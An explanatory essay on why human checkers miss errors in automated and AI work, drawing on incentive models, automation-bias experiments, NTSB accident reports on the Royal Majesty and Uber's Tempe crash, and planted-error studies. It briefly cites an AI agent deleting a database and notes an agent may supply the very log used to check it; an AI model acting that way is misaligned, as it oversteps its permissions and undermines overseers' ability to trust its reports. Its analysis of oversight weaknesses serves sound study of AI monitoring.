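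If a missed error could cost $1 million, a check would still prevent $800 of harm on average, so it would be a serious mistake to stop checking. The person also has to know roughly how often the AI fails. In the model behind *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect how much effort they put in, and so help determine whether a better AI leads to better results.

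Moray and Inagaki's objection has some merit when applied to the 1993 experiment. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel management, and a missed malfunction did no harm because the simulator corrected it after ten seconds. But under the same instructions, the alternating group detected far more failures and did no worse on those two tasks. The constant group seems to have gained nothing on them by neglecting the gauges, so its behavior is hard to defend as a good division of attention, although it may have saved some effort.

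### Paying people to stay vigilant

Saving effort can be sensible for a worker but bad for the employer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this conflict gets worse as AI improves.

Suppose an employer can't see how carefully a worker checks an AI's output, and so pays a reward *R* for each correct result. Let *k* be the cost to the worker of checking one task carefully. With *e* and *d* again standing for the error rate and the detection rate, checking raises the chance of a correct result by *e·d* if the worker fixes every error found. It therefore pays the worker only if

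*R·e·d* ≥ *k*, or *R* ≥ *k*/(*e·d*).

If *k* is 50 cents and *d* is 0.8, the reward must be at least $12.50 when the AI gets 5% of tasks wrong, and at least $125 when it gets 0.5% wrong. The employer has to pay this on almost every task, because almost every result is correct whether or not anyone checked it.

More elaborate pay rules don't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on which results are correct, it must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof covers spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, though it allows pay to grow much more slowly under some rules than in the simple case above.

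The proof also assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. If fines were allowed, an employer could create the same incentive by charging the worker $125 for every wrong result, which would cost a careful worker only about 12 cents per task on average. But a worker can't pay a fine large enough to match the harm from a disaster, and many would refuse such a contract.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer in this position may delay adopting the AI, do without a checker and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. If an AI were predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, people could concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail.

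Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks, and pays a bonus only when the worker corrects one of these. In the example above, with planted errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of $12.50 would make careful checking worthwhile however good the AI became. The bonuses would cost the employer about 50 cents per task on average. The employer must know the right answers to these tasks in advance. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or workers could learn to spot them and ignore the rest.

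### Errors that people attribute to an AI

In two recent experiments, people had to check work they believed an AI had done. Neither experiment began with a long run of good work, so they show how people treat an AI's errors but not the effect of high reliability.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but which the researchers had prepared. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Because the bonus was small and hard to win, the result is only weak evidence about whether better pay would work.

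The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate automation bias, because people were less likely to correct the AI when they had to supply the right figure themselves. People in that condition missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work seems to have made them demand more evidence before reporting an error, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

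The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot, although those rules were on the screen. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that first impressions fix people's view of a system, though three figures may be too few to form an impression.

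All of these figures carried an AI label, so the experiment can't show whether people would treat a person's errors differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version, which had four right answers, and 2 in the other, which had one. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked what grade the work deserved.

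When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The gap is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that estimates the gap at 0.30 points. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as able and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague in both versions. The researchers also didn't assign these opinions at random, so something else could explain both the opinions and the grades.

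According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Beck and colleagues similarly found that people with a favorable view of AI missed more of its errors.

The teachers weren't good at correcting a colleague either. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put a teacher three points from the fair grade. The teachers were still about 1.4 points away on average, so they removed only about half of the error, even though every answer was already marked for them.

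## Two accidents in which the person watching missed the fault

Trained people have missed faults even when lives were at stake, where we might expect them to watch more carefully than in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has examined two such cases. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Both machines were easy to correct. An officer could switch the ship to manual steering in a moment, and the car's operator could take control immediately by steering or braking.

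### How the Royal Majesty left its course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, and the fault began less than an hour later with a loose cable. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the events from then until the ship ran aground.

The ship found its position with a GPS receiver. At 12:52 the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose at the connector. The cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, but investigators couldn't establish what had pulled it loose. The signal came back at 13:09 and failed for good less than three minutes later.

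Without satellite signals, the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate did not correct for wind and current. The receiver's messages included a code marking these positions as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that code. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or frozen positions, while Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected any autopilot to read the code. Each assumption was reasonable, but together they let the autopilot accept estimated positions as satellite positions.

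The autopilot then steered to keep the estimated position on the planned route, while an east-northeasterly wind and the sea pushed the ship itself toward the west-southwest. After about 33 hours the ship was 17 nautical miles off course, an average drift of half a knot. The bridge's main radar screen, which displayed a map of the route, showed the ship on its planned track the whole time.

The crew met one cue after another:

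| Time | Cue | Who met it | Why it changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9, 12:52 | A one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm | Probably nobody | The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected a louder alarm |
| Rest of the voyage | Small letters on the receiver's screen, "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) | Every officer who read positions from that screen | They knew the letters but didn't register them, perhaps because they had often seen them during brief failures |
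| June 10, 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy on the radar | Chief officer | It appeared when and where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, and glare kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights | Lookouts, who told the second officer | He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket's radio towers, which ships in the traffic lanes normally can't see |
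| 20:42 to 20:46 | Radio calls from two fishing boats | Possibly the second officer | The calls didn't sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Second officer | He trusted the GPS, supposed that the radar had missed the buoy, and told the master he had seen it |
| Last 40 minutes or so | Shallow water | Nobody | The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbor setting, instead of the usual 3 meters |
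| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | A lookout, who told the second officer | He acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The radio calls show how someone who believes an error can misread the evidence against it. One fisherman told the other in Portuguese that the cruise ship was "very wrong", and their calls in English gave its true position. But an officer who believed his display would have assumed that the position was another ship's. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer hadn't answered.

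For the rest of the voyage, a logging device on the bridge's rear wall printed courses that alternated between 197° and 0°, while the ship was heading about 336°. Investigators later used the printout to determine when the failure occurred.

At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the second officer took over the steering. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using a 6-mile range. The master ordered a hard right turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

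### Two displays with one source

The officers had reason to think that a GPS failure would be obvious. When the signal had dropped out before, usually for a few minutes, the map had jumped around the screen and a loud alarm had usually sounded. They called this "chopping". They had come to rely on the alarm instead of reading the status letters, but it did not sound on this voyage.

The alarm compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded if the two were more than 200 meters apart. This was a good way to detect jumps in the satellite signal. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor.

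Let *x* be the ship's true position and *b* the drift that neither calculation allowed for. The receiver gave *x* − *b* + *u* and the autopilot gave *x* − *b* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are small errors of their own. The alarm measured the difference:

|(*x* − *b* + *u*) − (*x* − *b* + *v*)| = |*u* − *v*|

The drift affected both positions equally, so they did not move apart even as it grew to more than 150 times the alarm's threshold. The autopilot also kept restarting its own estimate from the receiver's latest position, which would have kept the two close anyway.

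The master's check had the same defect. He required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and when he visited the bridge he looked at both the chart and the radar map. But the officers copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart and the map would have agreed wherever the ship was.

The chart room had an independent source of position, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. It gave the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The navigator expected Loran-C and GPS to differ by at most a mile in the open sea near Bermuda. At half a knot, the drift would have exceeded a mile in about two hours, so regular comparison should have exposed the fault on the first day, or at the latest as the ship neared the US coast, where Loran-C was more accurate. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00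 on June 10 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since the ship must have been roughly 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

A second check generally helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors because both use the same faulty source, 10% get past, and the person checking is more confident than before because the checks agreed. Someone who checks an AI agent's summary against the agent's own log has the same problem as the master whenever the log is wrong.

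### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its driving software to a Volvo SUV and employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 21:58 on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision from the car's data and camera footage.

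| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown and stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", at times predicting that she will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
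| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds it can no longer steer around her and starts a one-second pause before any braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
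| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

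Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. Uber accepted more misses by the software in return for fewer false alarms, and it relied on the operator to catch those misses. But the software didn't signal to her when the pause began, and her first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

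Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

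The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules forbade. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. The road had street lighting, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even under full braking, so by the time the operator looked up, it was too late to stop before hitting Herzberg.

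Earlier in the same drive, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control only three seconds later. Avoiding the crash depended on her noticing a problem without an alert.

The board called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But the show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have decided beforehand that she could watch the road and the show together. Her attention didn't simply fade during a long watch, as it did for people watching Mackworth's clock. The software's past success may have encouraged her decision, or she may have been in the habit of using her phone at work. The evidence isn't enough to tell which.

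### How Uber supervised its operators

This operator's job was to notice problems, and Uber made that harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have spotted a hazard and would also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

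Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and because supervisors reviewed so little video, nobody knows how many others broke the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had never been reprimanded, and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

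Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber had become complacent too. Because the tests were going well, the company decided it didn't need a dedicated observer. It made too few checks on operators who seemed reliable, much as the operator made too few checks on the car.

### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB states a probable cause for an accident but doesn't assign legal blame. It attributed the Royal Majesty accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It attributed the Tempe accident to the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed for Tempe were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's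 insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

This puts the operator first and her employer, Uber, second. Uber's choices seem to deserve more weight than that, because the company designed a system that relied on operators' constant attention and then hardly checked whether they were watching.

After the grounding, the NTSB asked STN Atlas to build systems that compare several independent position receivers, and asked Raytheon for alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them. It told the cruise line to train its officers formally and to have them confirm the ship's position with landmarks, depth readings and buoys.

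After Tempe, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. By then, Uber had already gone back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It had also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

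### Hours against seconds

The ship's officers had 33 hours to notice their fault, and the car's operator had about five seconds. The extra time helped the officers little because they kept checking the same source. The master found the error within minutes of the ship veering, once he looked at the radar, which showed the actual coast. In Tempe, the view through the windshield was accurate, but the operator wasn't looking at it. An independent display would not have helped her, but an earlier alert might have saved Herzberg's life.

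A second person would probably have helped in the car, but a cue also has to reach someone who understands it and is willing to doubt the display. The ship's two lookouts noticed and reported the strange lights and the discolored water, but the officer who received their reports had a convincing map in front of him and didn't ask what the sightings meant.

Both problems can occur together when an AI agent does the work. The agent may act too fast for a person to step in, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database, and then supply the record people use to check what it did.

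### The faults that nobody investigates

Accident reports are good evidence of how accidents happen. In both investigations, machine records established the order of events, to a fraction of a second for the car, and later tests confirmed how the ship's receiver behaved. But the reports can't show how often people miss faults, because when someone catches a fault in time, there is usually no accident for the NTSB to investigate.

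Suppose that *N* faults occur and that each missed fault has a chance *a* of causing an accident. With *d* again standing for the detection rate, the expected number of accidents is

*N*(1 − *d*)*a*.

If every missed fault causes an accident (*a* = 1), we would expect one accident from 100 faults with a detection rate of 99%, but also from two faults with a detection rate of 50%. We can't tell from the accident alone which case is closer to the truth.

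Both reports mention faults that people caught. The Royal Majesty's officers dealt with repeated episodes of chopping, and the Tempe operator took over promptly when the system disengaged. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that number doesn't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many of those trips included a hazard that the software mishandled. Some misses do no harm. On her previous lap, the Tempe operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened.

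Hindsight makes the cues look clearer than they were. The investigators knew where the ship had been, so they could pick out the few moments in a long voyage that mattered. The officers encountered the cues one at a time, among routine lights and radio chatter. This difficulty excuses the chief officer, who saw a buoy where he expected one, more than it excuses the second officer, who reported a buoy he hadn't seen.

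The two reports also support complacency as an explanation less strongly than they appear to, because both rely partly on the same flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The 1997 report cites the experiments to explain why the officers monitored the GPS so poorly. The 2019 report cites them too, and adds the Royal Majesty accident as further evidence.

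## How many errors human checkers find: experiments with planted errors

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from accident reports, but they can measure one by experiment. They insert a known number of mistakes into a piece of work, ask people to check it and count how many they find.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones a piece of work contains. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace this idea to a 1972 proposal for testing software, in which one team member plants errors in a program and another tests it. Suppose the tester finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are just as easy to find, those 30 are also 60% of the total, so the program contained 50 real errors and 20 remain.

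That condition is hard to meet because people tend to plant errors that are simple to define and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. According to Aurigemma and Panko, the method has given good estimates for easy errors and poor ones for hard errors.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. The trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), tested whether reviewers do better when they must sign their reports or don't know who wrote the paper. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they mentioned.

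Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors each time.

After the first paper, one group attended a training session, another worked through a self-taught package and a third had no training. ASAPbio, a scientific publishing organization, reports that both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from a wider set of studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

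Reviewers who rejected a paper reported more of its errors than those who didn't. For example, over 60% of them pointed out that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers may still have noticed more errors than they wrote down, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight others. But if that were the main reason they reported so few, those who rejected a paper should have reported fewer than the rest.

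A journal can reject a paper for one serious flaw, so it can tolerate a low detection rate better than someone who must fix every error.

### Spreadsheets and proofreading

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of error-finding from several fields. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found 60% of errors on average in nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants. Proofreaders found 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. An earlier review, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), gives a detection rate of about 70% for mistakes that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live".

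The earlier review reports that programmers who inspect code alone find 40% to 60% of errors, while the later one reports 20% to 40%. These averages are therefore rough, and they combine tasks of very different difficulty.

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them. In 14 laboratory studies, people working alone made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. If a company's profit figure depends on 100 cells, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or 98%. If an inspector finds and fixes 60% of errors, each cell's chance of being wrong drops to 1.56%, but the chance of at least one error is still 79%.

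Averages also hide large differences between kinds of error. In a 2004 study, Warren Anderson asked 65 people with nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience on average to inspect a spreadsheet containing 15 planted errors. On average they found 37%. Aurigemma and Panko list the results for each error, including these:

| Planted error | Share of inspectors who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
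| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Date fault of the "Year 2000" kind | 2% |

Panko warns that people seldom notice omissions, yet Anderson's inspectors found the missing variable more often than any other error. Inspectors may notice a gap in a formula fairly easily, but they have nothing on the page to inspect when a whole step has been left out.

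Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than others but found no more errors.

Aurigemma and Panko also tested whether people find errors that nobody planted as often as they find planted ones. Business students built spreadsheets from a written description of a company. The task had a single right answer, so the researchers could locate every error. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. This is close to the usual result for planted errors.

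Software did far worse on the natural errors than on planted ones. In an earlier study with planted errors, four checking programs scored between 27% and 84%. When Aurigemma and Panko tried two programs on the students' spreadsheets, the programs usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. The comparison is imperfect because Aurigemma and Panko used different programs and tested only their automatic warnings. Still, it is a reason to distrust any checker, human or automated, that has been tested only on planted errors.

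The student inspectors found 69% of errors in which someone had planned the right entry but made a slip, such as typing the wrong number. They found only 48% of errors in which the plan itself was wrong, where a formula can look normal because it correctly carries out the mistaken plan.

### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments put several errors into a short piece of work, far more than good workers and good AI systems produce. In a 2005 visual-search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched displays somewhat like baggage X-rays, and their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets became rare.

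A change in the checker's threshold explains much of the effect. Let *p* be the prevalence of errors, and let *L* measure the evidence, as the number of times likelier it would be if the item contained an error than if it didn't. A miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Reporting an error is worthwhile when

*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a checker should report an error at 50% prevalence whenever *L* is above 1. At 1% prevalence, *L* has to be above 99. It therefore makes sense for checkers to be more reluctant to report errors as errors get rarer, unless misses are much worse than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold at 1% prevalence is again 1. People seem to adjust to prevalence almost automatically, whether or not the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies it.

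The shift also happens in reverse. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, cites a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags held a target and people raised more false alarms.

A second threshold determines how long people search before giving up, and after many empty displays they may stop sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose instead that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts.

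Some misses are hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects. When 2% of displays held a tool, people missed 31% of the tools. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10%, the same as when tools appeared in 10% of displays. They had often seen the tool just after answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with under three seconds on a display in the experiment. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

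*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

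The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Time to think and years of experience evidently didn't keep them from missing cancers.

A stricter threshold was probably only part of the cause. Under the standard model of signal detection, a shift that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue during normal work, though with 50 cases of each kind this could partly be chance. In the laboratory they knew they were in a study, and no test could change only the prevalence, because radiologists at a real clinic would notice at once if half the patients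 had cancer.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set but the fourth. Screeners got better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. Players of the phone game *Airport Scanner* looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize.

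### What a second checker adds

An obvious response to a low detection rate is to have someone else check the work too. How much this helps depends on how independent the two checks are. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

0.16 + 0.24*r*.

The 0.16 is 0.4 × 0.4, the share of errors that both checkers would miss if their misses were unrelated. The 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a single checker's misses. At *r* = 0.5, both checkers miss 28% of the errors.

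Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each checker still misses 40% overall. But both miss the same 1% of the easy errors and the same 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors, so *r* is about 0.38.

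Anderson's results allow a rough estimate of *r* for real errors. Two of his inspectors working separately would both have missed about 45% of the planted errors on average, compared with 40% if every error had been equally hard to find. That makes *r* about 0.18, so a second inspector who truly worked separately would have been well worth having. But both would still have missed the date fault 96% of the time.

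Teams catch more errors than individuals. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), a group inspecting a spreadsheet cell by cell catches about 80% of errors. That is less than the 84% that just two people would catch between them if each caught 60% and their misses were unrelated.

A second look by the same person can also help. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) found that when people saw the same displays twice, most misses were random, so missing a target once did not make a second miss much more likely. But another experiment, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, found that people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. These repeated misses were especially common with harder targets.

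In practice, the second checker often knows what the first one found. Hospitals offer the best evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney studied 5,140 real doses, so they couldn't plant errors. Instead, trained observers followed 298 nurses and recorded what they gave. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared these records with the patients' charts. The reviewer counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

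Hospital policy required independent double-checks for 3,563 of the doses, which meant that neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. The nurses checked only 36 of these doses, or 1%, independently. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other some detail, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high partly because the definition of an error was broad.

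Where double-checking was optional, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed in other ways. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show whether they work.

Other evidence is more favorable to double-checking. In an earlier randomized trial in a clinical setting, it cut medication errors by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. That is close to the 30% reduction in the example with *r* = 0.5, where the rate fell from 40% to 28%. In a simulation with planted errors, most pairs of nurses missed the errors, but 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found them, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

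Nurses often skip steps when they double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse contribute, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Nurses can also complete a step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that double-checks could have stopped but didn't. In 14 of these, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognize the mistake.

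### Planting errors in everyday work

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an employer can plant some to make them more common. Airports in many countries do this. Their Threat Image Projection system adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener who spots it that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

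Authorities have used the system mainly for training and measuring performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether known targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays held a T. The students found more real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones. The extra displays helped equally whether they came in one block or were scattered throughout, and false alarms stayed very rare.

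Planted targets only helped people find real targets of the same kind. In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. A third experiment tracked people's eye movements. The planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%, but people didn't inspect more of each display. They looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted target.

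Most other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there, did work. But this means people pick an item from every bag, and when researchers added a second question about whether that item was really a target, people again missed the rare targets.

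Planting has drawbacks too. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts of common targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases in breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

The extra work would be modest even for a very reliable AI. If 1% of its outputs are wrong, adding 10 planted errors to every 100 outputs raises the error rate to 10%, because 11 of the 110 are then wrong. If only 0.1% are wrong, 11 planted errors per 100 outputs have the same effect. Someone must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work. Evans and colleagues, for example, had to block each of their fake patients from the hospital's official reports.

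### Whether these rates apply to AI's work

These experiments used errors that people had made or invented, and an AI's errors may be harder to find. An AI seldom makes typing slips, which are among the easiest errors to notice, so a larger share of its errors may be bad plans carried out correctly. That alone might not matter much, because most of the errors in the students' spreadsheets were already of this kind, and inspectors who found 56% of all errors found 48% of these. But a plan can be much harder to judge than a student's income forecast. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of the errors that they needed the reporting rules to spot.

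An AI may also go wrong in places where a person wouldn't, for example by inventing one figure in a column it has otherwise copied perfectly. A checker who knows how people make mistakes may not think to look there. But some of these errors are so strange that they stand out.

The rarity of errors is the clearer reason to expect lower detection rates. The 60% average for spreadsheets comes from people looking for errors in work that contained many. Someone checking an AI that is right 99% of the time is in a situation closer to the radiologists', and may also face hundreds of kinds of error that each occur very rarely.

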